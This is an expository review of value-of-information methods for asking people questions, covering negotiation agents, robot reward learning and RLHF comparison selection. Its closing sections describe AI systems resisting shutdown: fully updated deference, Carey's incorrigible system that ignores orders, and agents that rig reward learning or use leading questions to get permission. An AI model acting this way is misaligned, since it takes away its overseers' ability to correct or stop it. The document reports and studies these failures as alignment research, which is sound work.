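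Myopic rules remain in use because planning a full series of questions takes so much computation. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* describes the series as a sequential decision problem but selects each question by its myopic value. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025), which covers systems that decide which missing facts to acquire, gives the same reason for the popularity of such rules. An older way to avoid the problem is to value many observations together. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991), the task is to diagnose a condition from independent pieces of evidence. Each piece multiplies the odds by some factor, so the logarithms of the factors add up. With many pieces, that sum is roughly normally distributed, so one can estimate how likely a whole batch is to change the decision.

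### An exact rule for questions during a negotiation

For some problems, a much simpler rule is optimal. *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) studies an agent that bargains for a user and can ask the user exactly how good a possible deal would be, with a penalty for each question. It shows that this is the same as a problem the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps one prize at the end.

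Each unknown offer gets an index z, which is the solution to

E{ max(x − z, 0) } = c

Here x is the uncertain value of making the offer, allowing for the chance that the other side refuses, and c is the question cost. If the agent already had an option worth z, the expected benefit of asking about this offer would equal c. The agent then follows these steps.

1. Calculate the index of every unknown offer and sort the offers from highest to lowest.
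2. Compare the highest index with the value of the best known option, which may be to break off the negotiation.
3. If the index is higher, ask the user about that offer, update the best known option and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop asking and take the best known option.

The agent needs to calculate each index only once per round of asking, because an answer about one offer gives no information about the others.

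Baarslag and Gerding give the example of Alice, whose agent is buying software. The supplier has proposed offers 1 and 2, and there is a 50% chance it would accept offer 3. Having no software is worth 0.2 to Alice, and each question lowers her utility by 0.2.

| Offer | Utility to Alice | Average value of making the offer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
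| 3 | between 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.325 |

The agent first asks about offer 1, the riskiest. If its utility is above 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise the agent asks about offer 3 and proposes it whatever Alice says. This plan has an expected value of about 0.353 after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. A myopic agent would ask about offer 3 first, because asking only about offer 3 has a net value of 0.325, compared with 0.32 for asking only about offer 1. It would then stop, and Alice would be about 0.03 worse off. Starting with offer 1 is better because it could turn out very well, and if it doesn't, offer 3 is still available.

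Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. For question costs between 0.1 and 0.7, it did better than asking about everything, asking at random, or asking about the offer with the highest expected value after costs. When a question cost more than about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and break off the negotiation. Baarslag and Gerding drew the users' true utilities from the same distributions that the agent believed in, so they didn't test the rule with a wrong prior.

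The rule depends on the offers being independent. It doesn't apply to Boutilier's ring, where a question about one outcome changes the chances of its neighbours and each decision involves two outcomes. The same problem arises with a woman's utilities for related outcomes of a pregnancy. Negotiation research has since returned to myopic methods. *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) derives a myopically optimal rule for when to stop asking the user before a fixed number of negotiation rounds. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes a 2020 competition in which agents started with a partial ranking of the possible deals, and the main challenge was that any further question carried a penalty.

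Baarslag and Gerding also allow the agent to propose or accept only offers it has asked about, so the user never ends up worse off than without a deal. This rule lowers the value Alice can expect. Offer 3 is certain to be worth at least 0.8 to her if the supplier accepts it, so proposing it without asking carries no such risk. Doing so has an expected value of 0.525, compared with 0.353 for the best plan with questions. Without the rule, no question would be worth asking at a cost of 0.2. An assistant that can book a flight without asking first should likewise compare every plan that includes questions with the value of acting at once.

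## Robots that learn a reward function by asking for comparisons

The prenatal program could ask about individual outcomes because its designers had listed all 108, but nobody could list every way a household robot might pick up a plate. The robot's owner may care about speed, distance from the wine glasses and what happens if the plate slips, but few people could say how much weight each deserves. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues used an easier kind of question, in which the robot shows two movements and the person picks the better one. From a series of these choices, the robot learns a reward function, a scoring rule it can also apply to movements nobody has compared. Researchers call this active reward learning when the robot selects the questions itself.

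### From a choice to a belief

The robot describes each movement ξ by a few measurements Φ(ξ), such as its average speed and how close it comes to an obstacle. The reward is a weighted sum of these,

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

and the robot has to learn the weights ω. The designers choose the measurements, so if they leave out noise, the robot can't learn that its owner hates noise.

People sometimes pick the worse movement, especially when the two are nearly equal. The choice model allows for this:

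P(picks ξ₁ | ω) = exp R(ξ₁) / [ exp R(ξ₁) + exp R(ξ₂) ]

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in reward between the two movements. If the difference is 0, the person picks each movement 50% of the time. The person picks the better movement 73% of the time if the difference is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Machine-learning papers call someone who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, and the version for two options the Bradley-Terry model.

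After each choice, the robot updates its beliefs with Bayes' theorem:

P(ω | choice) ∝ P(choice | ω) × P(ω)

Suppose the owner is equally likely to be careful or hurried. A slow, wide movement has a reward 2 higher than a fast, close one for a careful owner, and 2 lower for a hurried owner. If the owner picks the slow movement, the probability that they are careful rises from 50% to 88%. Unlike in the prenatal program, a mistaken choice only shifts the probabilities, and later choices can shift them back.

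### Questions that people can't answer

A popular way to select the next comparison was volume removal, which Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had applied to robots in 2017. If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out some of the possible weights, and the best question would rule out as many as possible on average. Since people do make mistakes, the method multiplies the probability of each ω by the chance that such a person would give the answer. It then measures how much of the total probability disappears before the robot rescales it to 1. On average this is

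1 − Σ P(q)²

where P(q) is the robot's overall probability of hearing answer q. For two options the maximum is 0.5, which the method reaches whenever the robot expects a 50/50 split.

Two identical movements also produce a 50/50 split. Any answer then halves the probability of every ω, so half of the total disappears, and rescaling restores the robot's original beliefs. The robot learns nothing, yet no other question can score higher. Bıyık and colleagues proved this and concluded that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually ended at a more useful one.

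Their alternative is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about ω:

I = H(answer) − E{ H(answer | ω) }

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person finds the choice so hard that even someone who knew their weights couldn't predict the answer. Subtracting the second term favours questions that are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer. If the two movements are identical, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

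Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot learning how fast its owner wants it to move. The owner's favourite speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal may lead the robot to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. To put numbers on this, suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the favourite speed. Most owners would then pick the better of the two speeds only 55% of the time, and the question would yield 0.007 bits of information. Asking about 2 and 8 metres per second would yield 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much. Volume removal gives both questions the same score, 0.5.

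### The simulations and the user study

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria on four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task they drew 100 random reward functions and simulated a user for each one. The robot learned the weights faster with information gain in all four tasks. Depending on the task, the simulated users gave an average of 5.1 to 6.0 wrong answers with volume removal and 2.8 to 3.5 with information gain. Questions picked at random led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so volume removal's harder questions account for much of the difference.

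Letting users answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further, to between 1.1 and 1.7 with information gain. It also sped up learning, partly because the robot learns from that answer that the two movements have similar rewards.

In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations and 12 about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the final movement the robot learned from those questions. These differences were statistically significant, but the groups were small, and the participants had ranked the features beforehand to help them answer consistently. People who haven't thought about their preferences would probably make more mistakes.

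### A stopping rule in bits

The robot stops asking when the best available question yields less information than it costs. It asks question Q only if

I(Q) − c(Q) ≥ 0

where c(Q) can reflect the time an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the comparison is to interpret. Bıyık and colleagues prove that looking further ahead can't help. Information has diminishing returns, so an answer adds no more on average after other answers than it would have added at the start. If no single question is worth its cost, no series of a set length is either. The value of a decision doesn't behave this way. In the dinner example, one guest's answer was worth nothing without the other's. In bits, each answer counts as 1 and the two together as 2.

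The proof doesn't cover a robot that decides after each answer whether to go on, and such a robot can do slightly better. The first flight question yields 0.236 bits, so if each question carries a penalty of 0.24 bits, an assistant following the rule won't ask it. But a second question after the answer "time" would yield 0.260 bits. An assistant that asks the first question, and asks the second only after "time", gains 0.335 bits on average for an average penalty of 0.331. The difference is only 0.004 bits in this example, so the rule is still a good approximation.

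A bigger difficulty is that the cost must be in bits, and nobody knows how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. In the simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the cost so that the robot would stop asking roughly when further answers hardly improved the learned weights. With that cost, the robot stopped close to the best moment for 100 new simulated users. So the rule can detect when learning has levelled off, but Bıyık and colleagues didn't base the cost on any measure of how much the questions bothered people.

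### Bits and value can disagree

As with the flight questions, the number of bits an answer provides can be a poor guide to its value. Suppose a robot has to clear the table and put away all the plates. It doesn't know whether its owner prefers the blue plates or the white ones, and considers the two equally likely. It also has to choose between a short path past a vase and a detour that always loses 20 points. There is a 10% chance that the owner would be very upset if it passed so close to the vase, in which case the short path loses 100 points. Otherwise the short path loses nothing.

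If the robot asks nothing, it takes the short path, with an expected loss of 10. If it knew how the owner felt about the vase, it would take the detour 10% of the time and the expected loss would fall to 2, so the answer is worth 8 points. The table compares the three criteria, assuming that the owner answers the last two questions correctly.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain, in bits | Value of the answer |
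|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two identical movements is better? | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Do you prefer the blue or the white plates? | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Would you mind if I passed close to the vase? | 0.18 | 0.47 | 8 |

If each question carries a penalty of half a bit, a robot that uses information gain would ask about the plates and then take the short path past the vase. If the penalty is 5 points per question, a robot that uses the value of the answer would ask only about the vase.

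### Valuing a question by what the robot would do

Value is harder to compute than information gain because the robot has to work out what it would do after each possible answer, and planning even one course of action can take a lot of computation. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, looked for ways to reduce this work. One example is an assistant that recommends housing in Boston and could ask about price, parking, public transport and much else. Many programs avoid the computation by choosing questions that reduce overall uncertainty, but Cohn points out that this can be a poor substitute when only a few of the unknowns affect the decision.

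Cohn proved that if the assistant can ask one question with up to k possible answers, the best question asks the user to choose among k ways for it to behave. Any question with k answers leads to at most k different behaviours, one for each answer, so if the assistant describes those behaviours and the user picks the best, the result is at least as good. In the vase example, asking "Shall I take the short path or the detour?" is also worth 8 points. The proof assumes that the user can judge the behaviours correctly, but an owner who has forgotten about the vase may pick the short path.

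Sometimes the assistant can't ask the ideal question, for example because the options are too complicated to describe. Cohn's method first finds the ideal question, then picks the available question whose answer would reveal most about the answer to the ideal one. This still measures uncertainty, but only uncertainty that matters to a decision. The method picked questions of nearly the highest value when the available questions were varied and at least some were valuable.

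Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, apply the value criterion while a robot is already at work. Their simulated car can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. It begins with a set of driving styles that a passenger might want, and it has learned in advance how good each action is under each style. At every step it considers pairs of actions that it could ask the passenger to choose between. For each pair it estimates how much the answer would improve its next action, and it asks about the best pair if the improvement exceeds a threshold. (The printed formula finds the best action separately for each style before averaging, which would make every question worth zero. The car has to average over the styles first and then choose one action, as the text of the paper describes.)

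Myers and colleagues tested this with 22 people, who drove five times with each of three methods. One alternative asked at random moments, and the other asked whenever the car's estimate of its best action's value was very uncertain.

| | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
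| "Asked at the important decision points" (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The uncertainty method mostly repeated the question it had just asked, probably because the answer did little to reduce the uncertainty that had triggered the question. The value method avoids this because it assigns no value to a question whose answer can't change the next action. Survey respondents rated it significantly better than the random method on every question, but significantly better than the uncertainty method only on whether it asked at the important points.

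The car's rule is myopic, which biases it against asking. The rule also scores each action as if the car would know the passenger's style from the next step on, so it overestimates the value of acting now. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors may partly cancel out, because the car will often ask later at the points where the styles call for different actions. They chose the threshold to produce the number of questions they wanted, rather than by measuring how much a question burdens the passenger. They also assume that the passenger answers at once, which is a strong assumption in city traffic.

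### One reward function, many tasks

Like the flight question, the vase question is worth more if the robot will use the answer repeatedly. A reward function also lets the robot use answers in other tasks. The question about plates is worth nothing while the robot is clearing the table, but becomes useful if the robot will later set it. If the wrong colour loses 4 points, knowing the owner's preference is worth 2 points per meal. If asking loses 5 points, the robot comes out ahead by the third meal.

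The best argument for information gain is that a robot that doesn't know which tasks lie ahead can't calculate how useful each fact will be, so learning the reward function in general is a reasonable substitute. If the robot has some idea of its future tasks, it can average the value of an answer over them, which again ranks the vase above details that will seldom matter.

The number of questions worth asking grows more slowly than the number of tasks, because each answer adds less than the one before. Suppose that doubling the number of answers N halves the loss per task, and that this loss would be a points after a single answer. Over T tasks, the total loss is

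T × a/N + c × N

which is smallest when N = √(aT/c). With a = 80 and a question cost of 5, the robot should ask 4 questions before a single task and 40 before a hundred similar tasks. It asks ten times as many questions in all but only a tenth as many per task.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related problem, in which a learning program sees the reward for an action only if it pays to look. In one of their methods, the number of times the program looks at the reward for an action in a given situation is

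N = k × E × VOI / c

E is the number of rounds still to come, VOI is the value per round of knowing that reward, c is the penalty for observing it, and k controls how readily the program observes. The formula accounts for reusing each observation, and it gives fewer observations as the end approaches. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best strategy for repeated choices among a fixed set of options is to make observations at the start and then stop for good, because waiting leaves less time to use what the program learns.

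They also found situations where an observation has no value however long the program runs. Every game of chess passes through the starting position, so knowing its reward can't improve any move. In a test environment with many such unavoidable states, the value-based methods did better than the alternatives because they avoided the penalty for observing them. In another environment, a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the value-based methods earned more reward but made so many observations that the penalties left them worse off overall. Krueger and colleagues suggest a smaller k. The square-root calculation also supports a smaller k, since a number of questions proportional to the number of rounds will be too high when there are thousands of rounds, and here there were 4,096.

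A myopic program runs the opposite risk of stopping almost immediately, because one more observation rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many observations in a row it would take to change which option looks best, and compare the total penalty for making them with the expected loss from committing now. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) addresses the same problem by planning ahead through a tree of possible actions and observations.

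### When people don't choose as the model assumes

All of these methods rely on a model of how people choose, and a wrong model can make a robot far too confident. Suppose the robot in the first example assumes that owners pick the better movement 88% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. It expects 0.47 bits from each comparison but gets 0.03. After three choices of the slow movement, it is 99.8% sure that the owner is careful, when the correct figure is 77%. It will therefore stop asking too soon and have less reason to defer when somebody corrects it.

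Errors in the model can also be systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots with a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality to robots that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. The wrong assumption did much more harm than the irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks toward a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A robot that assumes the person considered both infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

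A robot can make a similar mistake about which options a person had. If a shopper buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper pack, a robot that assumes they saw both may infer that they like paying more. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the worst case such errors push the robot toward the opposite of the true reward function. The risk is lower when the robot asks a person to compare two movements it has just shown them, because it knows what the options were.

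Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that one can construct small biases in people's behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human choice, so better models lead to better rewards. These models are unlikely to be perfect. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that perfectly Boltzmann-rational people would need to know exactly how good each option is for them, and people who are still finding out what they like don't know this.

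Bıyık and colleagues show how a robot can learn some features of the choice model along with the weights, such as how large a difference must be for a particular user to notice it. In their simulations, the "about equal" option still helped when the robot had to learn this threshold. But the robot can learn only the features that the model includes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two patterns that no Bradley-Terry model can represent properly. First, people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. Second, people differ from one another. If half of them strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, their pooled choices look the same as those of a population that doesn't care about length.

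### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers train language models with the same kind of data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually fit the reward model by assuming that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Since the trained language model may serve millions of conversations, tens of thousands of comparisons can be worth paying for, but researchers have recently been trying to use fewer.

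The largest reported reduction in the number of comparisons comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and 100 small networks each estimate the probability that a person would choose one response over another. A person then compares the two responses on which these estimates differ most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched standard training that used 200,000.

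Its least informative pairs resemble the identical movements in the robot example. In one such pair, the model wrote "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." when asked whether a sentence about drinking water was positive or negative. All the networks predict a 50/50 choice between two equivalent responses, so their estimates agree and the method skips the pair. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

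Part of the tenfold saving comes from updating the language model after every batch of choices, which improved results even when the pairs were chosen at random. A larger reward model, trained on human choices, made the choices in place of people. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, extrapolating from much smaller runs.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of selecting pairs from the responses of 30 language models. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. The paper's own two methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for a pair with a large difference in quality. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, first for a language model fine-tuned directly on the comparisons and then for a reward model trained on them.

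| Selection | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |

InfoMax was about as good as random selection for training the reward model but clearly worse for training the language model. As in the vase example, the comparisons that give the most information about people's preferences are not necessarily the ones that most improve what the system does. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected with DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset. A language model provided all the labels.

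Other researchers consider the effect on behaviour when choosing which comparisons to ask for. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) targets uncertainty about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the model. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, also allow for the biases of language models that act as judges. A judge may overrate long answers on some topics and underrate them on others. These biases can cancel out on average, but not if the selection favours one of those topics. Across 17 judges, their method reduced the estimated loss from imperfect training by 29.1% compared with a similar method that ignored judges' biases when choosing pairs.

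Choosing questions by information gain was long limited to simple reward functions because it requires sampling many possible reward functions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make it practical for neural networks by tracking uncertainty in only a few of the directions in which the network's parameters can vary. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) reports good results from varied pairs with moderate differences in reward, and finds that comparing responses to different prompts further reduces the number of labels needed. *ActiveDPO* (2025) outperformed the other selection methods tested with the same number of labels.

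Choosing which pairs to compare hasn't helped in every test. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of up to seven billion parameters and found almost no improvement over random selection in how often judges preferred the trained model's responses. They suggest that a modern model's own responses are already varied enough for it to learn most of what it needs from random pairs. Selection did help in one unstable case, the smallest Gemma model. Random pairs sometimes ruined that model's general abilities, with an average drop of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks under one judge, while selected pairs left them intact. They tested only one selection method, so their result doesn't contradict the savings from DRTS or DeltaUCB.

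In their tests, each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as a round with random pairs. Whether the extra computing is worthwhile depends on the price of a label. If the labels for a round cost 100 times as much as the computing for a random-pair round, as they might with medical experts, selection saves money if it reduces the number of rounds by more than about 16%. If an AI judge makes the labels as cheap as that computing, selection has to eliminate more than 90% of the rounds.

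## The off-switch game: when a system has nothing left to learn from asking

A robot that learns what its owner wants by asking will at some point stop asking. If it has learned the wrong thing by then, the owner needs to be able to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would have a reason to let its owner do this. A robot with a fixed goal usually has none, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. The paper proposes a robot that tries to maximise its owner's utility without knowing exactly what that is. In this arrangement, called an assistance game, the owner and the robot share one payoff, but only the owner knows what produces it, so the robot has to learn from what the owner says and does.

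In the off-switch game, the robot considers a single act whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It has three possible moves.

- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the act and wait. The person then allows the act, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

### What waiting is worth

A fully rational person allows the act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two moves, is therefore

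Δ = E{ max(U, 0) } − max( E{U}, 0 )

This is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) about U, the act's value. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost sure which.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, which is 4 more than acting, because the person stops the act whenever it would be harmful. If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, the value of waiting falls to 4.

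| Chance that the act is good | Acting | Waiting, person never errs | Waiting, person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

If p is the chance that the act is good and e is the person's error rate, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). A robot that leans towards acting should therefore wait only if e is below 1 − p, that is, if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. At p = 0.6, the robot acts alone once the error rate exceeds 40%. At p = 0.95, the limit is 5%.

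Waiting can be worth less than acting because a robot that waits must accept the human's decision. An assistant that asks about a flight can ignore the reply, so asking can't lower its expected utility if the question takes no time or attention. At p = 0.95, a robot that could ignore an order to stop would do so, because it would still calculate an 83% chance that the act was good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

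Δ = σ² E{ π′(U) } − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an act worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. The first term offsets that loss if the person is more likely to allow better acts, but it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The paper's example of a case where the robot shouldn't wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red off switch.

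Designers could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

Even a small burden can outweigh the gain from asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking is worth 10 on average, and proposing the hotel and waiting for her answer is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5. If the burden of being asked subtracts 5, the assistant should ask in the first case and book without asking in the second. Neth adds that the assistant might mishear Alice. In the second case, an error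 rate of just over 1% is enough to make booking at once the better choice, even if asking is no burden.

### Fully updated deference

In this game the robot defers to the person because it is uncertain, and the person's answers tend to reduce that uncertainty. Suppose the robot starts at p = 0.6, the person errs 20% of the time, and the same kind of act will come up repeatedly. One approval raises p to 0.86. This is above 0.8, so a myopic robot would stop waiting for approval after the first act, even though there would be a one in seven chance that all acts of this kind were harmful. A robot that planned ahead would collect more answers first, but it too would eventually stop asking.

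Arbital's wiki entry *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable AI might not defer even at the start. Suppose it has three theories of what people value, and its programmers reach for the off switch when it begins to act on one of them. This suggests the theory is wrong. If the AI had to choose between guessing again and shutting down, it might well shut down, because people would then pursue whatever they really value. But it would expect to do better still by avoiding shutdown, gathering all the evidence it can, and acting on the result, so it has a reason to resist. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence can resolve, the AI averages over it and behaves as if it had a fixed goal.

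Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. They write that with other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

An AI that has learned people's values correctly does no harm when it stops deferring. The objection concerns an AI whose prior or learning rule was wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. This AI has a good reason to ask people which colour they like, but once they answer "red" it has no further use for them.

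### Wrong models and disobedience

A small programming error can remove the incentive to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a system can choose a safe act worth 1 or a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct and can tell the system what to do. But in one system out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the system calculates that the risky act is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky act whatever the person says. This loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, which is enough to make the average result negative.

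Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty system still expects to gain by continuing. If the designers hard-code obedience to that one command, the person can order the safe act and shut the system down if it does anything else, which raises the average result to +0.9. But the faulty system will avoid situations in which the command works if it can. Carey also considers rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound system shut itself down, and one that only makes up for the reward lost by shutting down fails if avoiding the command brings even a small benefit.

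Total obedience also has disadvantages. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proved that if a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot with a correct model can do better by working out what the person wants and occasionally disobeying. For example, suppose someone always prefers the same drink but names the wrong one 20% of the time. If they order tea five times and then coffee, the odds are 256 to 1 that they want tea, assuming the robot initially considered both equally likely. But this calculation also assumes that the person never wants coffee for a change. If they do, the robot will still bring tea, with high confidence that it is right.

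### Testing the case for a wide prior

In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell replied that an AI becomes certain of something false only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero. He said an AI with a wide prior would continue to act cautiously, observe people and ask permission. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that an AI stops asking when it expects no further evidence to be worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain.

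The simulations by Milli and colleagues partly support Russell. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct model, and still did better than robots that obeyed every order. Robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Including too many features is therefore safer than including too few. But the robots with extra features also eventually learned to follow only the orders they judged best, so the extra features delayed the end of deference but did not prevent it.

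The same thing happens in the numerical example. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that an act is worth +10 but leaves a 1% chance of an unforeseen harm worth −1,000, and the person errs 20% of the time. Acting is worth −0.1 and waiting 5.9, so the small chance of harm is enough to make the robot wait. After one approval, acting and waiting are about equally good, at 7.5. After two, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting 7.9, so the robot stops waiting. It has treated the approvals as independent evidence, but if the harm is hard to see, the person may have missed it both times for the same reason.

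If the person never errs, asking has some value as long as the robot has any doubt. In the ±10 example, however, that value is only 0.1 when the robot is 99% certain, so it would stop asking if a question reduced the payoff by more than that.

Russell also argues that the learned values can be slightly wrong and still be good enough. If maximising them gives people at least 99.9% of what maximising their true values would, people are probably still far better off than without the AI. Yudkowsky expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to fall much further short. A wide prior makes value learning more likely to succeed, but it offers little protection if learning fails, which is when people would most need the off switch.

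Milli and colleagues suggest a check for such failures. The robot obeys for a trial period and records how often it would have followed a person's first order if it had acted on its own model. If it would often have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this check improved results when the model lacked relevant features. A check of this kind would not catch a fault Carey describes, in which a system can't tell a good action from a similar bad one. Such a system may predict every order correctly and still always carry out the bad action.

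### Answers that a system can influence

So far the robot could choose whether to ask but could not influence the answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, examine learners that can influence it. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with.

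The researchers trained simple agents on a small grid that contained the parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward. The mother's answer counted as correct.

- When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her before collecting the money, and scored 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9.
- When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither. It treated the two careers as equally likely to be right and took the money, for a nominal reward of 4.9. By the correct reward function it scored −0.1.

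In the first case, the question gave the agent no information but served as permission to take the larger reward. In the second case, the agent avoided asking because it would have received the wrong permission.

An assistant can't expect real evidence to move its beliefs in a chosen direction, because the posteriors average out to the prior. Suppose the assistant in the flight example asks "You'd like to save money, wouldn't you?", and 95% of price-minded users and 80% of time-minded ones say yes. If the assistant accounts for the leading wording, the EVSI falls from 11.2 to 2.8, so it has good reason to ask neutrally. But if it only needs a yes before it may book flight A, the leading question works better because it is more likely to get one.

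A system can sometimes distort its learning even if it can't change what it learns on average. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that is assigned a colour by a coin flip and rewarded if that colour wins. If the program can reverse the reward before the flip, it will be rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it is rewarded for helping, but the program can now earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

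Their remedy is to define the correct reward by something the agent can't affect, such as what the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. Agents trained this way took the right object in both cases above without asking anyone, because they already knew what the mother would say. So the remedy prevents rigging but not fully updated deference. It also has to be in place early, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process people can modify while it runs can be rigged.

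### Asking for permission

An assistant that asks "Shall I book flight A?" may be requesting information or authorization. The question loses its value as a request for information once the assistant can predict the reply, but it is still necessary as a request for authorization, because the user has the right to decide and hasn't yet agreed. Similarly, a surgeon who is sure that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask.

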